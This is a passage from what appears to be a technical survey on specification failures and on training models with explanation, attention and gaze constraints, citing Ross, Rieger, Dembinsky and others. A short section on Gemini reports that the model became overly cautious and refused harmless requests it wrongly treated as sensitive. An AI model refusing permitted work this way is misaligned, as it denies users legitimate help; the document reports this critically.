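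Google explained what went wrong the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a post by the senior vice president in charge. Raghavan writes that Google tuned the feature to show a range of people because Gemini has users all over the world, and somebody who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want every player to have the same ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests that should clearly not produce a range, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", where the user has already specified the person, or requests for people in particular historical or cultural settings.

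Google's goal of variety in people's appearance was sensible for the requests it had in mind, but the tuning lacked a condition on when to apply that goal. Roughly, Google wanted variety whenever a request left a person's appearance open, but the system also produced it in many cases where the request or the history had already determined how the person should look. A general test could easily miss this fault. If 1% of requests were historical, a system that failed on all of them but handled every other request well would still score 99%.

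Raghavan describes a second fault, which exceptions for historical scenes would not have fixed. Over time, the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

Google immediately turned off the feature for images of people and promised extensive testing before bringing it back. Raghavan doesn't explain how the tuning worked, so it's unclear whether the preference for variety came from training, from instructions added to users' requests, or both. The case therefore provides little evidence about any particular training method.

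### Who noticed

Amsterdam's own monitoring caught the reversed bias by nationality and gender, because the city was measuring both. People outside the three organisations were the ones who brought the other gaps to light:

| System | What the specification left out | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Parents | Journalists, using totals the city calculated for them |
| Smart Check | Whether to screen every applicant this way at all | Benefit recipients and advocates, before the pilot |
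| Variance Reduction System | The number of people reached, the size of campaigns and the cost | University researchers, partly by buying ads |
| Gemini images | Requests where a range of people is wrong | Users, within weeks of the launch |

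## Constraining a model's explanations and attention

A fairness constraint applies only to a model's decisions, so the hiring model could equalise hiring rates by rewarding long hair. An explanation constraint applies to the inputs used to make those decisions, and is most useful when two inputs carry the same information in the training data but only one has a valid connection to the task.

Suppose a model estimates the severity $y$ of a lung disease from the size $x_1$ of a shadow on the lung in an X-ray film and the brightness $x_2$ of a sticker that hospital staff put on the film. The model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and in the training data $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$ are always equal. Every prediction on the training data is then $(w_1+w_2)\,y$, so all weights that sum to 1 fit perfectly and give the same value of the objective. Their predictions differ on a new film with a shadow of size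 1 and no sticker. Weights of 1 and 0 give the correct answer, 1, while weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5, and weights of 0 and 1 give 0.

A penalty on the square of the second weight removes the tie. For a film with $y = 1$, the objective becomes

$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + \lambda w_2^2$$

which is zero only when $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, for any positive $\lambda$. A general penalty on large weights, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, would not do this. Among weights that sum to 1, it favours 0.5 and 0.5. Somebody has to tell the learner that the sticker is the irrelevant input.

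The size of $\lambda$ starts to matter when the shortcut fits the training data better than the valid input. Suppose the sticker still matches the severity exactly, but the shadow measurement contains random error with a variance of 0.1, against a variance of 1 for the severity (with an average of 0). Minimising the average squared error plus the penalty gives:

| $\lambda$ | Weight on shadow | Weight on sticker |
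|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

Without the penalty, the model does not use the lung at all. With it, the model's reliance on the sticker soon becomes small as $\lambda$ increases, but never reaches zero.

### A penalty on irrelevant gradients

In this linear model, $w_2$ is also the input gradient for the sticker, the rate at which the prediction changes with $x_2$. A neural network has no single weight for each input, but it does have an input gradient for each input of each example. Ross and colleagues therefore train with the loss

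$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term rewards right answers. Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model assigns to that class. An example adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it assigns a probability of 0.1.

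The second term concerns the model's reasons for its predictions. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if an annotator has marked part $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 if not. The term sums the squared input gradients at the marked parts, so it is zero only when small changes to those parts have no effect on the summed logarithms. The third term is the usual mild penalty on large parameters $\theta_i$.

The logarithms keep the penalty effective when the model is confident. In a two-class model that turns an internal score into a probability, a probability of 0.99 changes at only 0.0099 times the rate of the score, so a penalty on its gradient would have little effect. The sum of the two classes' log probabilities changes at 0.98 times the rate of the score. Ross and colleagues report only that the logarithmic version worked best in practice.

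They decided against rewarding large gradients in the relevant parts because even a relevant input often should have a small gradient, and because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be. For an irrelevant input, the gradient should be zero.

The marks can differ from one example to the next, so an annotator can mark an irrelevant object wherever it appears in a picture. An example can also have no marks, in which case it affects only the other two terms. If an annotator marked every part of every example, the penalty would push all the gradients towards zero, which would favour smooth predictions in general.

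Penalizing the gradients of irrelevant parts can also fail, because a network may lower the penalty by shrinking all its gradients, including those for the relevant parts. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by dividing the squared gradients of the irrelevant parts by the squared gradients of all parts. If the gradient is 3 for a relevant part and 1 for an irrelevant part, the penalty is $1/(9+1) = 0.1$. Halving both gradients leaves it at 0.1, whereas the undivided penalty would fall from 1 to 0.25.

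Choosing $\lambda_1$ is harder than choosing most settings. Developers normally try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data, but held-out data from the same source usually contains the same shortcut. In the X-ray example, this procedure would select $\lambda = 0$. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. In their tests, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a much larger one reduced the model to random guessing.

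### Toy Color, Decoy MNIST and Iris-Cancer

The first test used an artificial dataset called Toy Color, with images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In one class, all four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row had three different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A model could classify every image using either the corners or the top row. Every time Ross and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way, it learned the corner rule. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, the model switched to the top-row rule.

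The switch took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, but only 50 when every small batch of training images included some annotated ones. With weaker penalties or fewer annotations, the model often used a mixture of the two rules.

Annotations could also reduce the number of labelled examples needed. When the marks covered everything except the corners, the model reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. Marking only the corners lowered accuracy on small datasets, because the remaining rule was harder to learn.

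Decoy MNIST is closer to a real problem. It is based on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which the network reached 98% accuracy in training and 96% on test images. Ross and colleagues added a small grey square to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square depended on the digit, from white for 0 to dark grey for 9. In the test images, the shade was random. With ordinary training, the network then reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant in every training image, test accuracy returned to 96%, the same as on the original digits. Marking the squares took no extra work here because the researchers had placed them themselves.

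A third dataset, Iris-Cancer, added flower measurements to tumour records so that the species of flower corresponded to the diagnosis. The network classified 92% of test cases correctly with the flower measurements and 81% without them. After training with a penalty on using the flower measurements, its accuracy was almost identical with and without them.

### Other attributions that training can constrain

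A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so it can miss an important input. Suppose a model's output equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A penalty on the gradient at $x = 2$ would therefore have no effect.

Expected gradients, a method from Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, avoids this by following the output along a path from another example. The attribution for input $i$ is

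$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x_i')\;\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $x'$ is a random example from the data and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that picks a point on the straight line from $x'$ to $x$. In the example, take $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is exactly how much the output changes.

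An accurate average requires many points, and an older method of this kind takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per example. Erion and colleagues found that one random point per example at each training step is enough, because the errors average out over many steps.

Their penalties also don't require anyone to specify which inputs matter. One favours similar attributions for neighbouring pixels, another favours similar attributions for related genes, and a third favours concentrating most of the total attribution in a few inputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the pixel penalty more than doubled accuracy on test images with heavy random noise, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 85%. The researchers had allowed a loss of up to 10% when choosing the penalty's weight. With a limit of 1%, the gain in robustness was modest.

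Some shortcuts have no location that an annotator could mark. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own colour in training, and the test images reverse the colours. The misleading colour is in the same pixels as the informative shape. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, handle this with contextual decomposition, which splits a network's output, layer by layer, into a part $\beta$ that comes from a chosen group of inputs and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else. Their penalty is the distance between $\beta$ and a target value:

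$$\lambda \sum_i \sum_S \big\|\beta(x_{i,S}) - \text{target}_{i,S}\big\|_1$$

where $S$ is a group of inputs in example $i$. A single pixel can show a colour but not a shape, so Rieger and colleagues set the target for single pixels to zero and left larger groups free. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%. Penalising input gradients left it at 0.2%, and expected gradients reached 10.0%, which is what random guessing would give. On Decoy MNIST, where the square has a clear location, all three methods reached between 97% and 99%.

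The score of 31% is still far below normal performance on handwritten digits. The penalty only partly moved the model from using colour to using shape, even though the target was designed for this one shortcut.

An explanation constraint can also increase the attribution given to an input. In an experiment with the COMPAS court records, Rieger and colleagues encouraged a network to give more importance to race and its interactions with other inputs. The false positive rate fell from 47% to 39% for black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants, with no loss of accuracy. Hiding race from the network gave rates of 44% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. These are averages over only five runs, but the direction of the changes is consistent with Lipton and colleagues' argument that a model may need information about group membership to treat groups more equally.

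Grad-CAM works on larger regions of an image. An image network contains layers of grids, called activation maps, each of which records where a certain visual pattern occurs. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, give the formula for a class's attribution at each position $p$, which in slightly different notation is:

$$a_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\partial s}{\partial M_k(p)}, \qquad G(p) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k a_k\, M_k(p)\Big)$$

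Here $s$ is the network's score for the class, $M_k(p)$ is the strength of pattern $k$ at position $p$, and $P$ is the number of positions. The first formula gives the average rise in the score as the pattern becomes stronger. The second sums the maps, weighted by these averages, and sets negative values to zero. For example, if two patterns have weights of 0.5 and −1, a position where their strengths are 2 and 0 gets an attribution of 1, and a position where both strengths are 1 gets 0. A developer can compare the resulting coarse map with an annotator's mask.

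Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, tested several of these methods on the same data. They used Decoy MNIST and a similar dataset with pictures of clothing, Decoy Fashion-MNIST. The table gives accuracy on test images where the squares no longer match the labels:

| Training method | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.9% | 58.3% |
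| Penalty on input gradients in the square | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM in the square | 97.4% | 78.6% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition of the square | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| Reward for Grad-CAM on the relevant region | 96.6% | 58.2% |
| Extra training images that weaken the link between square and label | 98.9% | 87.7% |
| Ordinary training on images without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% |

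The original gradient penalty did as well as any newer method in this table. It is suited to a small square in a known place, so the result doesn't contradict its failure on ColorMNIST. Rewarding the relevant region didn't help on the clothing images. A model can rely on both the clothing and the square, so increasing attribution on the clothing need not reduce it on the square. This supports the decision to penalise the irrelevant parts.

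A low attribution by one method doesn't guarantee a low attribution by another. Penalising input gradients on the digits cut the square's share of the gradient attribution from 23% to zero. Its share according to LIME, which estimates importance by altering parts of the image, fell only from 60% to 32%.

The benefits are much smaller on real medical images. In a public collection of 21,654 photographs of skin lesions, about half of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the cancers do. Rieger and colleagues penalised the model for relying on the patches, which raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.89 on test images without patches. Leaving the images with patches out of the training data gave 0.88, so the shortcut had not hurt performance much. Friedrich and colleagues found that none of their methods improved accuracy on a version of the same collection.

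Rieger and colleagues also report that the penalty on input gradients lowered the AUC to 0.75. That comparison is weak because the method ran short of memory, so they could try only a limited range of settings. Training on a gradient requires computing the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed. Contextual decomposition avoids this problem. Rieger and colleagues also found it faster than expected gradients, but Erion and colleagues attribute that result to errors in the reimplementation of expected gradients and say that their own method is often faster.

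### Why an explanation can replace labels

In the Toy Color experiment, the model needed far fewer labelled images once it had annotations. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) use PAC learning theory to explain why. A constraint rules out candidate models before the learner sees any labels, so the learner needs fewer labels to choose among the rest. In the X-ray example, the rule $w_2 = 0$ leaves one number to learn instead of two.

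Their main result can be written, slightly simplified, as

$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{lowest error among the allowed models} \;+\; 2R_n \;+\; 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for $n$ labelled examples. $R_n$ measures how well the allowed models could fit random labels. A varied set of models can fit almost any labels, so a good score on the training data is weak evidence that a model will do well on new data. A constraint makes the set less varied, which reduces $R_n$.

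The first term can also increase. If severity depended a little on the second input, the rule $w_2 = 0$ would exclude the best model, however many labels were available. An imperfect explanation can still be worthwhile when labels are scarce, because the gain from a smaller set of models may outweigh this loss. With plenty of labels, the loss outweighs the gain.

Pukdee and colleagues calculate the size of the gain for a linear model. If there are many inputs and an expert knows the direction of the correct input gradient to within an angle $\tau$, the constraint multiplies the bound on $R_n$ by about $\sin\tau$. An angle of 6 degrees reduces the bound to about a tenth. Getting the same reduction without the expert would take about 100 times as many labels, because the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. For a simple neural network, the constraint improves on the standard bound only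 if the expert's tolerance is tight enough, and larger networks need a tighter tolerance.

The learner can check an explanation constraint on unlabeled examples, which are usually easy to get. But a model that meets the constraint on a sample may break it on new inputs, just as a fairness constraint can fail on new people. In an experiment with small neural networks, those trained with a fixed penalty for breaking the constraint did poorly at meeting it on new inputs. Pukdee and colleagues did better by alternating two steps. They first find a model that meets the constraint and makes nearly the same predictions as the current model. They then train the current model on the labels and on the other model's predictions. Their method also saves time, because computing the penalty took 2.5 times as long as computing the ordinary loss.

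They tested the method on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, using 150 examples with explanations and 500 unlabelled examples. The explanations came from simple rules, such as treating the word "delicious" as a sign of a favourable review. In most settings, the method was more accurate than both ordinary training and the fixed penalty.

The theorem assumes that new data comes from the same source as the training data, so it shows why explanations reduce the number of labels needed, but not why they help against shortcuts. As long as the sticker matches the severity, a model that reads the sticker makes no mistakes. Hong and colleagues analyze the case where the background of an image changes and the object stays the same. They show that a model that ignores the background changes its predictions less, which limits how much its error can rise. They also show that a mask covering only part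 of the object removes information that would have been useful even on familiar images.

### Matching attention to a human map

Attention weights invite the same treatment as attributions. They already form a map over the parts of an input, and they add up to 1, so a developer can compare them directly with a map of what people consider important. A common loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i A_i \log\frac{A_i}{H_i}$$

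where $A_i$ is the model's attention weight on part $i$ and $H_i$ is that part's share of the human map. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two maps are identical.

For "the film was dull", suppose the human map gives "dull" 0.85 and each other word 0.05. Equal attention of 0.25 per word has a divergence of 0.90, while attention of 0.7 on "dull" and 0.1 on each other word has a divergence of 0.07. Because the formula isn't symmetrical, putting attention on a part with almost no human weight raises the divergence much more than ignoring one of several parts that people marked. It therefore acts more like a penalty for attention to irrelevant parts than a reward for attention to relevant ones. The human map can't contain exact zeros, because any attention there would make the divergence infinite.

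This loss does not fully control how much a part affects the output, because other layers can still amplify or cancel what the part contributes through its attention weight.

The early work used text. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) used 2,000 film reviews, 1,800 of which came with passages that annotators had marked as reasons for the verdict. The average review had 32 sentences, about 8 of which contained such a passage. The paper's network represents a review as a weighted sum of its sentences. One version learns the weights only from the verdicts, while the other sets each weight to its estimate of the probability that an annotator would have marked the sentence.

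The version with human marks classified 90.0% of the 200 test reviews correctly, against 88.5% for the version without them. The difference is only three reviews, and the figures come from the best of several runs, so this is weak evidence that the marks improved accuracy. The marks had a clearer effect on explanations. Each version highlighted its three most heavily weighted sentences, and paid judges compared these highlights for the 166 reviews that both versions had classified correctly. The judges preferred the version with human marks for 43% of the reviews and the version without them for 20%, and rated the two equal for the rest. The version without marks tended to highlight sentences about the plot.

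In the reviews that both versions got wrong, the version trained on human marks tended to highlight sentences that supported its mistaken verdict, while the other more often highlighted sentences that pointed to the correct one. The sample was small, but it suggests that training on rationales can make a wrong answer look better justified.

### Gaze as a training signal

Marking passages takes extra work, whereas an eye tracker can record where people look while they do something else. In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang (2025) trained vision-language models, which take images and return text, on first-person videos from people who wore a camera and an eye tracker during everyday activities. The models had to describe what the wearer was doing or would do in the next two seconds.

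To build the human map, they turn each gaze point into a blurred spot and combine the spots from a period of about 200 milliseconds, roughly the time the eye rests on one place. They shift the older spots to follow movement in the video and discard any whose target has gone out of sight. They then divide the map into the same patches the network uses and apply the loss above during training, after which the model needs only the video.

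They tested five models and scored each description by how close it was in meaning to a reference description, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores for future actions rose from 0.59–0.65 to 0.68–0.75, and scores for current activities rose by 0.05 to 0.07. The share of a model's ten most heavily weighted patches that fell within the human gaze map increased from 42% to 68%.

The extra attention block that the method adds to each network doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because models with the block but without the gaze loss scored about the same as the original models or lower. A penalty ten times stronger than the best one lowered the scores slightly, perhaps because people don't look at everything that matters for the task. The models also kept most of their advantage on a second set of videos without further training.

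The scores measure agreement with reference descriptions written by another AI model, GPT-4V, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a description is accurate. In a separate test, human judges who didn't know which model had produced which description found clearly invented content in 41 of 200 descriptions from the original model and 28 of 200 from the gaze-trained one. Assuming the two sets of judgements are independent, that difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could still be due to chance.

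Gaze is probably unusually helpful for this task. People tend to look at an object just before they reach for it, so the wearer's gaze contains information about the action the model has to predict.

A radiologist's gaze is less directly related to the diagnosis. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 240,422 chest X-rays for training, only 1,711 of which have gaze recordings. In those recordings, radiologists described their findings aloud while reading the image. The loss matches each spoken sentence with the image patches the radiologist was looking at, so it constrains the similarities between sentences and patches, which play the same role as attention weights.

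The system, CoGaze, outperformed earlier ones by large margins on several tasks, but it also had other new features, including access to the patient's history. Adding only the gaze loss raised the F1 score, which combines missed findings and false alarms, from 0.507 to 0.522 for 14 kinds of finding in written reports. Removing the patient's history from the complete system had a larger effect, lowering the score from 0.525 to 0.499.

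The complete system's score rose with the amount of gaze data, from 0.489 with 18 recordings to 0.507 with 182, 0.517 with 856 and 0.525 with all of them. A simpler version scored 0.507 without any gaze data, so a handful of recordings may not help at all. Liu and colleagues' gaze maps gave more weight to the centre of each gaze point than to its surroundings. When they replaced these maps with a mask that treated every viewed area alike, the score fell from 0.525 to 0.509.

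Riju, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *Eyes on the Image*, report larger gains for a model that detects eight chest conditions. Their loss compares the model's map with the radiologist's in four ways, including the distance between the centres of the two maps, and gives more weight to good-quality recordings. The AUC rose by 4.4% and the F1 score by 13.3%. The version with gaze supervision also had a term that linked images to their written reports, so the gaze loss may not explain all of the improvement. The model's maps still had a correlation of only 0.306 with the radiologists' gaze, so gaze accounted for about 9% of the variation in them.

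### Where the preferred patterns come from

Every method so far needs a person or some other source to supply the pattern, and any mistake in the pattern becomes part of the objective. Rieger and colleagues point out that wrong or biased explanations produce a wrong and biased model, just as wrong labels do.

Experts are the most direct source and usually the most expensive. An expert can reduce the cost by writing a rule that a program applies to every example. Rieger and colleagues used such a rule to find the coloured patches in the skin photographs, searching for areas whose colour differed substantially from typical white skin. However, the penalty had less effect on patches whose colour was close to that of skin. The same rule might also mark darker skin as irrelevant, which would be a serious fault in a cancer detector for general use.

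Eye tracking needs special equipment, and a good deal of the data is unusable. Riju and colleagues started with 3,689 X-ray studies, of which 2,877 had everything they needed. Some recordings had damaged gaze tables or mismatched patient identifiers. Radiologists also scan images differently, and Liu and colleagues note that head movements add further noise. Even a perfect recording shows only where a radiologist looked, so it doesn't distinguish the areas that led to the diagnosis from healthy areas checked to rule out disease.

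Another model can produce the maps without any human marking. Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, gave a vision-language model the word "digit" and used the regions it highlighted as targets for a small image network. The network trained first only to match these maps, then on the maps and labels together. It reached 96.2% on Decoy MNIST, compared with 99.0% for the gradient penalty with hand-made masks. On ColorMNIST it reached 64.9%, about twice the result of contextual decomposition. The figures for the older methods are nearly identical to those Rieger and colleagues had published, so they probably don't come from new runs under the same conditions.

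The method doesn't require people to mark individual images, but it still depends on them knowing about the shortcut. For Decoy MNIST, the list of background descriptions included "corner patch". For ColorMNIST, the researchers reduced the maps to the digits' outlines because they knew that shape mattered and colour didn't. Yang and colleagues add that the vision-language model may pass on its own biases.

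General-purpose image models can also highlight the wrong part of an image. Hong and colleagues show a picture of dogs in which the Segment Anything Model, a widely used segmentation model, mainly marks the surroundings. When they blurred everything outside the masks, five classifiers did worse with this model's masks than with masks from a network trained for the task. That network learns to select regions that let the classifier recognise the correct class, leaving little in the rest of the image that would help it.

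The resulting system did better than six others on images from unfamiliar sources. But its masks depend on what the classifier already uses. In Decoy MNIST, an ordinary classifier could recognise most of the training digits from the grey square alone, so a mask trained this way could easily select the square and reinforce the shortcut.

Another way to save money is to ask experts about fewer examples. Younesian and colleagues let the learner choose which explanations an expert should correct. One of their strategies picks the examples whose attributions are most concentrated on a few parts, on the theory that shortcuts are simple and a model becomes confident about them early. They used graphs (networks of connected points) and added coloured points that gave away the label in training. An expert would correct 100 of the 700 training graphs over 20 rounds.

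With corrections for all 700 graphs, accuracy on graphs without the shortcut rose from 51–60% to 71–74%, depending on the type of network. With 100 corrections, accuracy ranged from 50% to 73%, and no strategy for choosing which graphs to correct was consistently best. Choosing at random was best for one of the four types of network, on these graphs and on a second dataset made from handwritten digits. Repeated runs of the same method often differed by 10 to 20 percentage points, so the experiment can't establish which strategy is best. The experts were simulated and always knew exactly which points were irrelevant.

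## Whether explanation constraints change what a model relies on

An explanation penalty acts on a number calculated from the model, such as the size of the gradient at a sticker on an X-ray film. A lower penalty doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the sticker, and better accuracy doesn't prove that it has started using the lung. A developer has to check four results separately:

| Result | How to check it for the X-ray model |
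|---|---|
| Accuracy when the shortcut fails | Measure the error on films whose stickers don't match the severity |
| Reliance | Compare predictions from the lung alone with predictions from the sticker alone |
| Agreement | Measure how much of the attribution falls on the parts a radiologist marked |
| Fidelity | See whether removing the parts with the highest attribution changes the prediction most |

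Researchers often call agreement "plausibility" and fidelity "faithfulness".

Suppose a model relies only on the sticker. An explanation that highlights the sticker has high fidelity, even though it doesn't agree with the radiologist's marks. If the explanation highlights the lung instead, it agrees with the marks but has no fidelity, and the model is just as bad.

Accuracy can also mislead, because it can improve on new films even if the model learns nothing about lungs. Suppose severity and sticker brightness each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and are unrelated on new films. A model that uses sticker brightness as its prediction then has an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, while a model that always predicts 0 has an error of 1. Training could therefore halve the error on new films just by stopping the model from using the sticker.

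### A benchmark with three kinds of shortcut

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) measured all four results on the same models. They pasted pictures of clothing onto small photographs and trained models to classify the clothing into ten types. Each set of 20,000 training images had one kind of shortcut: a coloured square in the top left corner, a background paired with the class (such as ships behind boots), or a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. It matched at the same rate in one test set and only at random in another. A further dataset had no shortcut.

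They used two kinds of network. ResNet18, a standard image network, started from scratch, while a vision transformer, a newer type based on attention, had already learned from a large collection of photographs. They trained both with four objectives from *VisFIS* by Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), separately and combined:

| Objective | What it adds to ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Images that show only the object, with the correct label |
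| Uncertainty | Images without the object, for which the model should give every class the same probability |
| Invariance | A penalty on attribution outside the object |
| Alignment | A penalty on differences between the attribution map and the object's shape |

With ordinary training, models learned the shortcuts. As the match got stronger, their accuracy rose on test images with the same match and fell on those with random shortcuts. Training with object-only images raised accuracy on the random-shortcut images by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while constraining attributions raised it by at most 1.6. Both gains are somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues reported each objective at the penalty weight that gave the highest accuracy on this same test. Gains were largest where the shortcut was strong, and not noteworthy on the dataset without one.

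Reliance was measured as each model's accuracy on the object alone minus its accuracy on the shortcut alone, so a model that is right for 70% of the objects and 30% of the shortcuts scores 40 points. When the shortcut was a corner square, the ordinary ResNet did better on the square alone than on the object alone at every strength of match. Object-only training shifted reliance towards the object most reliably, while constraining attributions had smaller and less consistent effects.

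The order was reversed for agreement. Constraining attributions raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 points on average, more than object-only training did. The improvement was clearest for gradient-based explanations, which training had targeted, and weaker for methods that hide parts of an image and measure how the output changes. Friedrich and colleagues had seen the same pattern on the decoy digits. The pattern suggests that training changed the gradients more than it changed the model's use of evidence.

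The fidelity test removes parts of the image step by step. Let $u_k$ be 1 if the model still gives its original answer after $k$ steps that start with the most important parts, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $v_k$ be the same for removal that starts with the least important parts. The score adds up the differences over all $n$ steps and gives early steps more weight:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,(v_k - u_k), \qquad w_k = \Big(1 - \frac{k-1}{n}\Big)^3$$

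With four steps, if removing the most important parts changes the answer immediately and permanently, every $u_k$ is 0. If removing the least important parts also preserves the answer for three steps, the score is 1 + 0.42 + 0.13 = 1.55. A random ranking would score about 0 on average.

No objective consistently improved fidelity. With strongly matched backgrounds, object-only training made the ResNet more accurate on random shortcuts and more reliant on the object, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. When the researchers combined all four objectives against a strong corner square, accuracy, reliance and agreement improved, but fidelity again fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think the training shifted the explanation towards the object more than it shifted the model's reliance. High fidelity doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies on the object, since an explanation that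 correctly points to the corner square also scores well.

### Why colour casts were harder to remove

Object-only training worked best on the corner squares and the strongly matched backgrounds. Cutting an image down to the object removes both cues and keeps everything the model should use. A colour cast, as in ColorMNIST, tints the object as well as the background, so the model can still infer the class from the colour of the cut-out.

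Penalising attribution outside the object has the same weakness, because a model could use the tint of the object's own pixels and keep all of its attribution inside the outline. The explanation would then match the rationale perfectly and could even have high fidelity, since those pixels would determine the answer. Randomly recolouring the training images would address the cue directly, but someone would first have to know that colour was the problem.

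The benchmark is artificial, and Dembinsky and colleagues constrained only one kind of attribution, the input gradient. They also didn't tune the four weights together for the combined objective, which might have improved its results. Results for the vision transformer were broadly similar, but it had less room for improvement because its initial accuracy was higher.

### Random rationales in visual question answering

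Doubts about explanation constraints go back at least to 2020, when researchers were using them in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. These models often learn to answer from the question alone. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" without using the image. The VQA-CP dataset reveals this problem by changing how common each answer is between training and testing. Two methods, HINT and SCR, trained models to be more sensitive to image regions that people had marked as relevant, and raised test accuracy by 8 to 10 points.

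Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with useless marks. In one version they reversed the human importance scores, so that the irrelevant regions counted as important. In another they drew new random scores on every pass through the data. The results for HINT, with a simpler method for comparison, were:

| Training | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the test |
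|---|---|---|
| No marks | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| Human marks | 73.9% | 48.2% |
| Reversed marks | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| New random marks on every pass | 71.9% | 48.1% |
| No marks, but a penalty on every answer | 78.0% | 48.9% |

SCR showed the same pattern. The method in the last row pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero on a fixed 1% of the training examples. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the gains came from regularisation, which means anything that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Here it made the model rely less on the question alone, much as a model that always predicts 0 avoids the errors of one that relies on a misleading sticker. On a dataset where the usual answers were the same in training and testing, HINT with human marks lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

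Models trained with the human marks were better at finding the relevant regions than models trained with useless marks, so the human marks did affect the explanations somewhat. But the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

### Masked X-rays

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) also found that accuracy and agreement can diverge. They trained a network to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays from two centres. In one dataset, most of the patients with the condition came from one centre in training and from the other in testing. The network's AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 when the condition and the centre were unrelated.

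They then trained on images with all the pixels outside a central circle shuffled, and tested on whole images. The AUC rose to 0.77, though it varied a good deal between runs. Overlap between the model's attributions and the circle hardly changed, rising slightly under one attribution method and falling slightly under the other two. GradMask, which penalizes gradients outside the circle, improved both the AUC (to 0.74) and the overlap, while the original gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues lowered the AUC to 0.57.

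In a second task, pneumonia was correlated with the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and the correlation was reversed in the test data. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.20, much worse than guessing. The method with the highest AUC, 0.68, penalised differences between the network's internal responses to the masked and whole images, but it did not improve the overlap. GradMask had the best overlap but an AUC of only 0.49, no better than guessing.

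Masking can also do harm when there is no shortcut to remove. When pneumonia and viewing direction were unrelated, masking lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50. A mask doesn't remove misleading cues inside the marked area either. Viviano and colleagues point out that a network may learn a pattern there and later respond to similar patterns elsewhere in the image.

### Rationales and misleading sentences

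Some text models have a built-in explanation. One part selects sentences, and a second part answers using only those sentences, so the answer can't depend on anything the explanation leaves out. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) asked whether training the selector on human rationales would help such a model ignore misleading text. During testing, they added a sentence that resembled the question or claim but didn't change the right answer. For the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, for example, they added that Jason Bourne was unmarried.

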